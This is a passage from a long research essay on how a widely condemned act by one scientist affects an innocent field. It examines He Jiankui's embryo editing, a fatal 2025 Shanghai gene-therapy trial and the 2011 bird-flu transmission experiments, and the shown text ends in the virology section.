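# What happens to a research field after an insider commits a widely condemned act

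## What is an insider's condemned act, and how could it harm a field?

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists, ethicists and officials around the world denounced him almost unanimously, and his own university joined them (Braun and Meacham, *The trust game*, 2019).

Nearly all other gene-editing researchers had no part in what He Jiankui did. But they share journals, funders and a public reputation with him, so one might expect them to lose grants, recruits or trust, or to face stricter rules. Whether a condemned act harms a research field in these ways, and how badly, is an open question. The evidence comes from scandals over faked data, experiments on people who had not properly consented, and dangerous viruses. The question also matters for AI safety research, which tries to prevent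 harm from AI systems, because a single AI developer could do something that the rest of the field rejects.

### Insiders and condemned acts

A research field consists of people and organisations who work on a common set of problems and who train, fund, review and hire one another. Its boundaries are loose, and different people draw them differently. A geneticist separates heritable (or germline) editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants can inherit the change, from somatic editing, which makes changes to a patient's body cells that are not meant to be inherited. A newspaper reader may think of both simply as "gene editing", or even as "science".

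An insider is a person or organisation that outsiders would recognise as part of the field because of their training, posts, funding or collaborators. A condemned act is conduct that most of the field's leading members and institutions publicly reject. Conduct that divides the field does not count, even if the dispute is heated.

Scientists are ordinarily better judges than outsiders of who belongs to their field, but outsiders should decide who counts as an insider after a scandal, because scientists then have a reason to redraw the line. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) used the term boundary-work for the way scientists attribute selected qualities to science to distinguish it publicly from something else. They do this to win ground from other professions, to keep authority and money for themselves by labelling rivals within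 science "deviant" or "amateur", and to protect their autonomy by blaming people outside science for the bad consequences of its work. When a colleague disgraces himself, scientists can easily combine the last two uses by labelling him a deviant and so placing the blame outside science. *Single-actor scandal or multiple-actor scandal?* distinguishes spillover scandals, which start with one culprit and end with many, from scapegoating scandals, which start with many and end with one. Boundary-work is in effect an attempt to prevent spillover by keeping the number of culprits at one.

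The law professor Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, called He Jiankui a rogue scientist and wanted colleagues to shun him, journals to refuse his papers and funders to abandon him. He may have deserved all of this, but expelling him afterwards cannot show that he was never an insider. Greely also names a collaborator at Rice University, and scientists at Stanford and Berkeley who had talked with him about editing embryos, and any outsider would have considered him a member of the profession because of these ties. Gieryn did not accuse scientists of bad faith when they draw lines between insiders and outsiders, and there is no need to do so here.

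### Fraud, unethical experiments and dangerous results

Condemned acts differ in what they do to knowledge, and this affects what colleagues ought to do next.

Some insiders publish false results. Hwang Woo-suk, a biotechnology researcher at Seoul National University, claimed to have cloned human embryos and was a national hero until the fraud came to light in late 2005. Because he had not cloned them, anyone who had planned experiments based on his claim had to plan again.

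Other insiders harm people or violate their consent. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, went ahead with the first gene therapy trials without approval, and lost positions and grants for it. He broke rules that protect patients. A colleague could consistently condemn such a trial and still believe its data, because a missing approval does not make a measurement false. So researchers who abandon a technique after an unethical experiment are not necessarily correcting a scientific mistake. They may be if the experiment also injured someone and so revealed a risk, but somebody has to establish that separately.

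Some research is dangerous because its results are valid. The standard example is experiments that make a bird-flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and a competent reader with bad intentions could use the findings. Such work is a borderline case of a condemned act because it seldom meets near-unanimous rejection, and virologists have argued over it for years.

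A single act can involve several kinds of wrongdoing. Greely's charges against He Jiankui included questionable consent, apparent fraud, secrecy and a gross imbalance of risks and benefits. Distinguishing between these kinds still matters, partly because statistics on retractions (journals' formal withdrawals of published papers) mostly concern results that proved unreliable. They are a poor guide to what happens after an experiment that worked but that nobody should have done.

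### Four routes from one act to a whole field

A spillover is an effect on people or work that had no part in the act. Spillovers could happen in at least four ways, and each requires different evidence.

#### Stigma by association

One harm is a loss of standing caused only by a link to the wrongdoer or the subject. It starts when the act becomes public. In *On Scandal*, the sociologist Adut defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression". He gives the example of Oscar Wilde, whose sexual inclinations were no secret in London for years, but who remained the star of its literary scene until his trials made them public. Once an act is public, the audience can spread the blame in two steps, which Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) traced among investors. Observers first extend their judgement from the culprit to the culprit's category. They then attribute the category's supposed fault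 to particular bystanders, some of whom lose much more than others. This study built on Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009), who found that after a series of scandals at one firm, withdrawals rose at similar firms that had done nothing wrong.

It is hard to predict which category an audience will place the offender in. When 122 Chinese scientists protested against He Jiankui's experiment, they feared for their country's science, calling the experiment a blow to the image of Chinese life sciences and unfair to honest scholars. An American working on somatic editing would have chosen quite a different category.

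#### The learning effect

In this case, researchers or funders withdraw because the scandal showed that a line of work had worse results or prospects than they had believed. For example, researchers at a laboratory may have thought a method was promising partly because of a certain paper. When that paper is discredited, they see the method as less promising and turn to something else. This would happen without public outrage, even if the culprit were anonymous and no newspaper had reported the scandal.

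Abandoning discredited work is also not clearly a harm. People who have spent years on a false lead lose out, but the field is better off. However, learning and stigma can look identical from outside. If a foundation stops funding laboratories near one where fraud occurred, it may think them tainted by proximity, or it may have reasonably inferred that the same shortcuts are common there. One partial test is whether people retreat from work that relied on the discredited result, which suggests learning, or from anything that merely resembles it, which suggests stigma.

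#### New rules

A scandal exposes, or seems to expose, a gap in oversight. Legislators, funders and journals face pressure to close it. They can hardly write a rule for one person, so they write one for a class of work, most of which other people do. Those people then face extra approvals, delays, or a moratorium, which is an agreement or order to stop a defined kind of work for a time. Greely feared that outsiders would impose clumsy requirements if scientists failed to set up their own means of reporting dangerous or unethical research.

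However, the number of new rules would be a bad measure of harm, because some rules prevent another disaster and others change very little. Braun and Meacham thought oversight of gene editing was plainly insufficient and wanted an international framework. Greely pointed out that the United States, the United Kingdom and most of Europe already outlawed making edited babies, and he asked what a call for a moratorium would add.

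#### Self-restraint

Fear of future rules, delay or blame can also lead researchers to give up work that is still permitted. This is called the chilling effect. For example, a scientist might consider how an ethics board or a reporter would react to a proposal, and propose a less interesting project instead.

This is the hardest of the four to document, since a proposal that nobody writes doesn't appear in the statistics. Gieryn describes a 1982 panel of the American National Academy of Sciences which warned that government controls on scientific communication would deter scientists from working on militarily sensitive subjects. This is only weak support, because the panel was predicting deterrence while arguing against the controls. Gieryn himself treats its report as an example of boundary-work.

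The four routes can reinforce one another. Public disgust makes new rules easier to pass, and even the expectation of new rules may make people cautious. A drop in activity after a scandal could therefore combine all four effects, and we could not tell from its size alone how much each contributed.

### Rivals who gain and fields that reform

A scandal can also help a disgraced firm's rivals, because customers who leave it have to buy from somebody else. Naumovska and Lavie (2021), in *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct*, weighed this competition effect against stigma, using 242 listed American software firms and 16 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1991 and 2001. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, Naumovska's own summary of the study, reports that the accused firms' shares returned on average about 31 percentage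 points less than expected over three days, and those of innocent peers about 2 points less. Peers lost more as their products came closer to those of the accused firm, but the effect reversed among the very closest rivals, and about five or six firms, out of an average of about 76 competitors, benefited.

In the same study, hedge funds and mutual funds, which have the resources to study an industry product by product, bought more shares in the close rivals, but banks and insurers did not. This fits the view that stigma is stronger when the audience sorts people into coarse categories. It also gives some reason to expect expert funders to punish innocent researchers less than the general public does. The evidence is limited because three days of share prices reflect what investors expected, and funders and students, a laboratory's closest equivalents to customers, may react far more slowly.

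The American Catholic Church's sex-abuse scandals provide longer-term but less consistent evidence. In *When the Dust Settles*, Piazza and Jourdan (2017) compared the Church's membership with that of sixteen other Christian denominations, county by county, and concluded that the greatest gains go to organisations that offer something similar but seem to enforce stricter standards. In *Substitution and Stigma*, the economist Daniel Hungerman found that people who left often chose something very unlike Catholicism. Baptist churches gained significantly, while the Episcopal Church did not. The two papers disagree about whether similarity helps. Their findings on strictness may be compatible, since Baptists are better known for it than Episcopalians, but together the papers do not support a confident forecast of who would gain from a scientist's disgrace.

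A field might also come out stronger as a whole. Adut holds that scandals help to solidify norms as well as change them, and he mentions a reading of Watergate as a ritual through which Americans reaffirmed their core values. In *After the Fall*, Pfarrer, DeCelles and colleagues (2008) proposed that an offending organisation can recover its legitimacy in four steps: discover the facts, explain them adequately, accept a fair punishment, and make consistent internal and external changes. The paper does not test this model, which was built for organisations with somebody in charge. Greely remarks that science has no president, prime minister or pope, so it is not obvious who could accept a punishment on behalf of genetics.

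### Working out what the act caused

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how much harm condemned acts usually do, because people remember the cases that had consequences. Adut denies that breaking rules is directly related to causing a scandal. Most French politicians of the twentieth century relied on illegal funds, and although this was widely known, it was scarcely an issue until the late 1980s. In the 1990s, at least nine hundred elected officials came under examination for corruption. Piazza and Jourdan (2024), in *The Publicization of Organizational Misconduct*, likewise start from the fact that some wrongdoing becomes a scandal while some gets little coverage and has little or no consequence for the offender. HEC Paris' *How Community Structure and Social Connections Catalyze Corporate Scandals* summarises Jourdan's finding that scandals are less likely to emerge in tightly knit, homogeneous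 communities, where people have more to lose by speaking up. Many research specialties fit that description fairly well. Their pasts probably include condemnable acts that did no visible damage because hardly anybody heard of them, and a fair estimate of the average harm would have to include those.

The French case suggests that if the public has already turned against a practice, that shift may cause both the scandal and the decline that follows it. The decline would then have happened without the scandal. Budget cuts, a better technique or a change of government may also coincide with the scandal and cause a decline. Three checks help distinguish these possibilities.

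1. Was activity already falling? More generally, which way were things moving before the act? Shortly after He Jiankui's announcement, the organisers of a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong called for a defined pathway towards clinical trials of germline editing, and one might take this for a reaction to him. Braun and Meacham argue that the ethical rationale had shifted at least a year earlier, when a report from the American national academies moved from forbidding such editing until it met certain criteria to permitting it if it did.

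2. Did something else happen? Naumovska and Lavie could largely avoid this worry by looking at three days of trading, which leave little time for other events. Research takes years to change direction, so here one needs a comparison instead: a similar field that lived through the same budgets and elections without the scandal.

3. Did the work move elsewhere? Hungerman estimates that the abuse scandal cost the Catholic Church two million members, and that a rise in other religious participation and in non-affiliation made up for the loss. Someone who counted only Catholics would have seen a collapse of religion, when part of it was a reshuffle. Scientists can move too, to another country, to a company or to a neighbouring technique, and sometimes they merely change what they call their work.

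Some of the checks can strengthen the case that a scandal harmed a field. If a field was growing by a fifth every year and then levels off after a scandal, it may have lost a great deal even though no annual count has fallen.

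## What happened to gene editing after the birth of edited babies?

He Jiankui had good credentials. He earned a doctorate at Rice University in Texas in 2010 under Michael Deem, held a research post at Stanford under Stephen Quake, and returned to China in 2012 through the Thousand Talents programme, which the Chinese state uses to recruit scientists from abroad (Christian, 2022, *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*). In Shenzhen he ran a state-funded laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology and founded at least two companies. Hardly anyone in his field defended his work on the edited babies. If one insider's condemned act can seriously damage innocent colleagues, it probably did so in gene editing after November 2018.

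### The experiment and its faults

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool in which a short piece of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can disable a gene. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. People who inherit two copies of a version of this gene that lacks 32 base pairs (the paired "letters" of DNA) are almost immune to HIV-1, the most common form of the virus. He Jiankui wanted to give embryos the same protection. Between March 2017 and November 2018, he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. One woman gave birth to edited twins in 2018, and another later had one edited child.

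The children did not need the procedure. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that clinics can keep a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm before fertilisation, and that He Jiankui's team did this. Editing therefore offered only possible protection later in life from an infection that people can avoid in other ways, and it carried risks that the twins could pass on to their own children. The data He Jiankui presented suggest that the experiment failed even by its own standards, since neither girl had the 32-base-pair deletion and the procedure had also altered DNA elsewhere in their genomes.

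The couples could hardly have weighed any of this. Their consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. It mentioned that the edit might miss its target but did not explain the possible consequences, and nobody told them that safer methods would protect a child from the father's virus. He Jiankui found them through a volunteer group for people with HIV, who face discrimination in China and had good reason to want a child who would escape it. He also hid from them that he had stakes in biotechnology companies, two of them in genetic testing.

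The official inquiry, by Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen, found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics review. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in place of the participants with HIV. He registered the trial in the Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, less than three weeks before he announced the births.

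Scientists learned almost nothing new about CRISPR itself from this. They had been saying since at least 2015 that the tool was not safe enough for embryos that would become children, and the twins' unintended mutations confirmed their fears. Researchers using CRISPR on blood cells had no scientific reason to think less of it in December 2018 than in October. The learning effect should therefore have been small, which makes the case a fairly good test of the other three routes: stigma, new rules and self-restraint.

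### Colleagues who knew

Many of He Jiankui's peers knew of his intentions, as Chen and colleagues stress, although he hid the project from regulators. The Associated Press reported in January 2019 that he had told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, about the pregnancy months before the announcement. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he stayed on as an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies. He Jiankui had also discussed editing embryos with Quake, with the ethicist William Hurlbut and with the gene-therapy researcher Matthew Porteus, all at Stanford. The university reviewed their conduct and announced in April 2019 that the three men had taken no part in the research and had told him of their serious concerns. Rice opened an inquiry into Deem, who had told the Associated Press that he was in China when participants gave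 consent. Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any human research on the project.

None of these colleagues gave a public warning before the births. A decent scientist might have kept quiet because the conversations were private, a plan is not yet an offence, and it was far from clear which office in which country would have acted on a tip. The World Health Organization later proposed a system for such reports. But the colleagues' silence counts against the description of He Jiankui as a lone rogue. Chen and colleagues also point to the role of the Chinese state, which had given him money and prestige. When the news broke, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an item celebrating "a historical breakthrough", and deleted it only as details and foreign condemnation came in.

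The authorities nevertheless punished very few people. An unpublished manuscript about the experiment lists ten authors, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, and three of them were penalised. This resembles scapegoating more than spillover, although not all ten were necessarily culpable.

### From denunciation to prison

He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube on 25 November 2018. The next day his university said that it had nothing to do with the experiment and that he had been on leave since February. The 122 Chinese scientists issued their protest at about the same time. The National Health Commission and China's learned societies for genetics and stem-cell research also condemned him, and the vice-minister for science and technology, whom Braun and Meacham quote, called the affair "shocking and unacceptable". On 28 November He Jiankui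 defended the work before a hostile audience at the Hong Kong summit. The summit's organisers called clinical trials too risky for now but asked for a pathway towards them. By 1 December government agents were guarding him in a university guest house.

In January 2019 investigators published their findings and the university dismissed He Jiankui. On 30 December that year, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who had injected the embryos, received two years, and Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The health ministry banned all three for life from working with human reproductive technology, and the science ministry banned them from applying for research funds.

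The charge was practising medicine without a licence. At the time, China had no explicit, legally binding rules on interventions in the human genome. Ethical guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo but had no legal force. Legislators closed this gap by amending the Civil Code and the Criminal Law, which now forbid anyone to implant an edited human embryo in a person or an animal. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, add that the country's main fund for basic research refuses to pay for heritable editing and checks laboratory projects on embryos for compliance. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for human genome editing that again excluded its use in reproduction.

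The criminal provision is the post-2018 change easiest to attribute to He Jiankui, because it came soon after his trial and prohibits almost exactly what he did. It placed hardly any burden on anyone else, since no respectable Chinese laboratory was implanting edited embryos.

Elsewhere, the scandal did not consistently lead to stricter rules. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved research on heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". It also suggested public discussion of whether researchers might grow embryos beyond the customary limit of 14 days. Some critics thought the revision prepared the way for heritable editing.

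### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Countries would voluntarily pledge to allow no births from heritable editing for a fixed period, without a treaty or a permanent ban. Afterwards, a country that wanted to proceed would announce its plan, discuss it with others and show that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory work on embryos that nobody would implant could continue, as could treatments that edit patients' body cells.

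There are two good objections to a moratorium, but neither is decisive. A moratorium binds only people who pay attention to norms, and He Jiankui had already ignored a near-universal one. Greely also doubts that a moratorium adds much where the law already forbids edited babies. But a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that although none allowed heritable editing, only 70 had clear policies against it. A moratorium could have added something in the other countries, about a quarter of the total. Its supporters also wanted to give legislators time to write rules, and that time could be useful even if a moratorium would not stop a determined offender.

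Christian raises a different worry: many leading CRISPR scientists have founded, advise or own shares in companies that use the technique, and they seldom mention this when they recommend policies. He does not show that money decided anybody's view. Still, a moratorium that stops heritable editing but exempts treatments for patients suits a scientist with a stake in such treatments very well, because it costs the company nothing and signals to the public that the disreputable work is somebody else's. In Gieryn's terms, this is boundary-work. The distinction may still be right, because descendants, unlike patients, cannot agree to a risk.

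In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They had a new reason to do so, because investors had begun to fund it. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, set out in 2025 to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease.

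### Did research on gene editing decline?

The answer differs for heritable editing, laboratory work on embryos and somatic editing.

No country had permitted heritable editing, so the scandal could at most postpone a first lawful trial. Some country might have approved one by now if He Jiankui had never acted, but a long postponement looks doubtful because interest in heritable editing continued, even though China treated his experiment as a crime. In 2019, with the affair still in the news, the embryologist Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues published an article on the great potential of heritable editing, and the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed using it against inherited deafness, though he did not obtain his government's approval. In 2020 an international commission of the American and British academies published recommendations on how a country might move towards clinical use.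 In May 2024 South Africa's health department released guidelines that were more encouraging in tone than those of other countries.

Editing embryos in the laboratory had already caused controversy three years before the edited babies were born. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou edited human embryos that could not have developed into children, to study a treatment for the blood disease β-thalassaemia. Many Western scientists objected. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper, and the head of one gene-editing company co-wrote an article called "Don't edit the human germ line". Zou and colleagues count more than ten similar papers by other teams within five years, and conclude that the ethical controversy over such work has disappeared in many countries. Their count doesn't separate the years before the edited babies from the years after, because it covers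 2015 to 2020 as a whole, but it does make a collapse in this research unlikely. In June 2026 Chinese science news carried two further reports of edited human embryos, one billed as the first precise edit and the other about how embryos develop.

He Jiankui may have made editing embryos in the lab seem more acceptable by comparison. Before 2018, such work was at the limit of what was considered acceptable. He Jiankui then went much further, and the 2019 call for a moratorium explicitly defended lab research. The timing fits this explanation, but acceptance was already growing before November 2018, and nobody has shown that the scandal sped it up.

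Somatic editing matters most here because most people who use CRISPR on human patients work in it, and it had no part in the offence. Chinese researchers in this area expected to suffer. Wei Wensheng of Peking University told Scientific American that condemnation from abroad might have a chilling effect on CRISPR work in China, and that scientists might find it hard to get approval for trials even in adult cells, though he had not yet heard of this happening to anyone. Lu You of Sichuan University, who led the first test of CRISPR in a person, thought the sentences would alert newcomers to the consequences of breaking the rules. Lu was describing the deterrence of violations, which is the purpose of punishment, rather than the chilling effect Wei had raised.

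Clinical research on gene editing appears to have continued after the birth of the edited babies. Lu's hospital had begun the first CRISPR trial in 2016. By 2023 the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 80 trials that used CRISPR against cancers, HIV, sickle-cell disease and other conditions, and more than 20 of them were in mainland China. The journalist 马 (2026) gives a wider count in *从技术并跑到落地困境，中国基因治疗的商业突围之路*, which includes cell therapies without any editing. By 2024 Chinese doctors and scientists had started 1,033 cell and gene therapy trials of the kind a hospital can run on its own initiative.

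In 2019, Deng Hongkui of Peking University and his colleagues reported that they had used CRISPR to disable the CCR5 gene in blood stem cells and had given the cells to a patient with leukaemia. He Jiankui had used the same tool on the same gene in the same country, and the report came less than a year after the scandal, yet Deng won international recognition for it. The transplant took place before the scandal, so the case can't show whether ethics committees became more timid. But scientists evidently distinguished between treating an adult patient and editing an embryo, just as hedge funds that studied software firms product by product distinguished between the culprit and bystanders.

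The field also prospered outside China. In December 2023 the American drug regulator approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease and the first CRISPR therapy to reach the American market. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia described a baby known as KJ, the first person to receive a CRISPR treatment made for one patient. Harvard University's *New research* (2025) explains that the treatment corrected a single wrong letter in his DNA that had left his liver unable to clear ammonia, and that half of the babies with his disorder die within a week of birth. KJ began to recover. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in April 2026 that patients in a Chinese trial of a similar technique no longer needed monthly blood transfusions.

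These figures are running totals, which can only rise, so without annual numbers we cannot tell whether growth slowed in 2019 and 2020. The United States is also a flawed comparison for China, because the scandal reached both countries. A mild slowdown could have gone unnoticed amid rapid growth, especially in China, where the government had made biomedicine a strategic industry and was promoting it heavily. But the totals would probably show a severe slowdown, and the large harm that Wei feared almost certainly did not happen. Funding is harder to assess than trials, but a field that had lost its funders would not have multiplied its trials in this way.

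Discussion of the ethics and regulation of human genome editing was the only thing that clearly increased. Zou and colleagues searched CNKI, the largest Chinese database of academic articles, for work on the subject and found fewer than 10 articles from 2015 and 205 from 2019. The number has dipped slightly since 2021, but it was still above 150 in 2023. Huang's experiment and the general growth of CRISPR must account for part of the rise, but Zou and colleagues describe the numbers as soaring after the He Jiankui affair. These counts don't show whether hospitals changed their behavior as a result, but a second scandal in 2026 provided some evidence on that.

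### The death of a girl in Shanghai

In March 2023 doctors in Shanghai diagnosed a four-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development caused in her case by a single wrong letter in one gene. The journalist Jane Qiu (2026), in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, calls her Mei and describes her condition as mild and improving with therapy and special education. The disorder had no cure, and that July her parents asked Zilong Qiu, a well-known neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, to develop an editing treatment for her.

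This was somatic editing. The plan was to use base editing, a refinement of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA, and to deliver the editor to her brain cells inside harmless viruses. She would have been the first person to receive gene-editing therapy aimed at the brain.

A Shanghai government task force later reconstructed what happened in a notice carried by 科学网, *上海市调查处置工作组发布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”情况通报* (2026). The family gave 5.337 million yuan to the research. Most of it went to a Guangzhou company that made the viruses and a Sichuan company that tested the treatment's safety in large animals. The family also gave team members money and presents worth about 1.06 million yuan. Yang, a Xinhua Hospital researcher on Zilong Qiu's team, took 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor, and Qiu himself accepted liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan.

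On 2 January 2025 the ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved the trial, whose only patient was the girl. The committee had noticed that the evidence on toxicity was too thin and had asked for more, but it approved the trial without receiving any. The safety report on monkeys, which was ready in February, contained warning signals. Jane Qiu reports damage to the liver and kidneys in animals that had received similar treatments. Zilong Qiu's team did not promptly pass the report to the doctor in charge of the trial. On 20 February the parents signed a consent form that mentioned serious complications but, by the task force's account, did not stress that their daughter might die.

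Doctors injected the treatment into her spinal fluid on 24 March. She died on 31 March. Two days later the ethics committee held an emergency meeting, concluded that the gene therapy had caused a fatal disorder of her small blood vessels, and ordered the study to stop.

The public learned nothing of this for almost sixteen months. Zilong Qiu's group had submitted a paper on the animal experiments to *Nature* in December 2024, and the journal published it on 18 February 2026, after several revisions. The paper did not mention the girl's death or her parents' money, although an earlier public draft had included thanks to families for their participation. *Nature*'s deputy editor told Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, that nobody had told the journal about a planned trial in people.

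The story came out in July 2026, in a joint investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch. Seven outside experts reviewed the case for Borrell's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*. They were concerned that the team had played down the risks when talking to the parents, overlooked danger signs in the animals and gone ahead although success was unlikely. One of the experts, Steven Gray, who develops viruses for gene therapy, said it "shouldn't have gone to trial". The parents asked the team to withdraw the paper. On 29 July *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers of concerns, including about its data, and the university began an inquiry.

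The Shanghai task force published its findings on 13 November. It found no fabricated data, but the paper did not always describe the team's methods accurately. Zilong Qiu and Yang lost their jobs and are barred from state research projects for five years. The hospital demoted the doctor who had led the trial and removed him as head of its research department. The head of the ethics office also lost that post, and the committee's chairman received a serious warning from the Communist Party. Health authorities penalised two hospitals.

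By then some officials had long known about the death. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) quotes *Science*'s report that the hospital had paid a modest fine to a local health authority after the girl died, while Zilong Qiu faced no public sanction. The dismissals followed less than four months after publication. The comparison is imperfect because the task force may have uncovered things the local authority did not know about, such as the presents. But the death, the weak review and the defective consent were the same in April 2025 as in November 2026. The case clearly illustrates Adut's point that publicity makes the scandal.

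### Did the reforms after 2018 close the gaps?

Chinese law now makes it a crime to do what He Jiankui did, which closes the legal gap, narrowly defined. The Shanghai trial did not break that law because it involved no embryo.

Both cases nevertheless involved an ambitious scientist pursuing a world first, a treatment whose risks outweighed its likely benefit, consent forms that obscured the danger, and hidden financial interests. The important difference is that He Jiankui had to forge his ethics approval, while Zilong Qiu's project received a real one from a respected hospital and needed no other. In China, a company that wants to sell a drug needs the national regulator's permission for its trials, but doctors at major hospitals can test certain new therapies after a local review instead. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) credits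 these investigator-initiated trials with speeding up China's biotechnology boom.

The reforms that followed the birth of the edited babies concentrated on heritable editing, in which almost nobody was active. Somatic editing was growing faster, but a hospital's own committee could still be the only barrier to a trial. In Shanghai, the committee saw the problem and approved the trial anyway. Chen and colleagues had warned of something like this in 2021, when they argued that the new standards and rules may not have changed the conditions and culture that produced He Jiankui. The reforms were not designed for somatic trials, so it would be unfair to say they failed, but legislators arguably addressed only some of the scandal's causes.

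China has since changed the rules for these trials as well. A State Council regulation that took effect on 1 May 2026 confines them to hospitals of the highest grade, sets stricter manufacturing standards and raises penalties. The journalist 吴 (2026) reports in *生物医学新技术告别“只进不退”，海南：患者死亡即强制叫停* that it also lets the National Health Commission suspend or end a study. The regulation cannot have been a response to the scandal over the girl's death, which became public almost three months after it took effect. Because she died in 2025, before the new rules applied, her death is not a failure of those rules either.

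These rules may not have saved her. The restriction to top hospitals would not have helped, because Xinhua is one. Researchers must now file their trials with the authorities, but filing does not require a national regulator to examine the evidence and approve the trial first. Officials can halt a dangerous study only if they learn of the danger, and the team had not even told its own clinical partner promptly about the monkeys. A draft rule in Hainan province would go further by requiring hospitals to stop a treatment and report within 24 hours if it is linked to a death. However, it covers treatments that a special medical zone has already approved, not trials like the one in Shanghai.

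The new scandal may affect more innocent researchers than the old one did. Reporters soon uncovered two more deaths, in trials of therapies from HuidaGene and RiboX, and in August 2026 two American lawmakers cited all three deaths when they urged the Food and Drug Administration to scrutinise study data from China more closely. They were grouping researchers by nationality, as the 122 scientists had feared in 2018. It is less clear whether this is stigma. Several researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients, and if they are right, it is reasonable for a regulator to trust Chinese trial data less.

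This time there is also a scientific lesson. The girl in Shanghai and a boy with muscular dystrophy, whose death became public in August, both had fatal reactions to treatments carried by the same family of viruses. In response, *The Lancet* called for the greatest caution in editing the brain or large amounts of muscle. Retreating from high doses of these viruses would show that researchers had learned from the deaths. But if foreign regulators and partners also turn away from careful Chinese trials that deliver the editor in some other way and report every injury, the people who run those trials will suffer for what Zilong Qiu's team did.

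## What happened to virology after the bird-flu transmission experiments?

In 2011 two laboratories made a deadly bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists have never agreed on whether they should have, but over the next fifteen years the American government repeatedly restricted such work, and the restrictions affected many researchers who had never handled bird flu. In gene editing, by contrast, nearly everyone condemned He Jiankui, and the rules that followed hardly affected anyone else.

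### The experiments and the fight over publication

The virus, H5N1, was devastating bird populations. Only about 600 people had caught it by early 2013, mostly from birds, but more than half of them reportedly died. It did not spread from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so. Two groups studied the question in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands adapted an H5N1 virus to ferrets. In both laboratories, according to *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* in the science magazine Undark, the virus began spreading through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages. This suggested that H5N1 might be only a few mutations away from spreading easily among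 people.

Fouchier said at the time that his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". It is still unclear how dangerous the virus was. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both scientists' projects. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, says that health agencies across the world had discussed the subject at the highest levels. Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the work, held that the benefits of publishing it in full far outweighed the risks. Other scientists feared that terrorists would use the papers as instructions, or that the research itself could start a pandemic. But many colleagues and their main funder supported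 the two men, so the experiments were not widely condemned, and virologists could not have cast the men out as geneticists later cast out He Jiankui.

In late 2011 American officials showed the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse. The board could not block a paper, but it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out certain details that could help someone do harm. In March 2012, after considering revised versions, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing one in full and by 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who sat on the board, recalls in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that he found the public health argument compelling, but that he sat exhausted in the airport afterwards,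 wondering "what if something bad does happen?" Both papers came out that year.

### A voluntary pause and a narrow rule

In January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live strains that already spread between ferrets. They defended their research as safe and important but acknowledged the public debate it had set off. They later extended the pause, then declared it over in January 2013, after three of the leading researchers had argued that some countries now met the conditions for resuming and others soon would.

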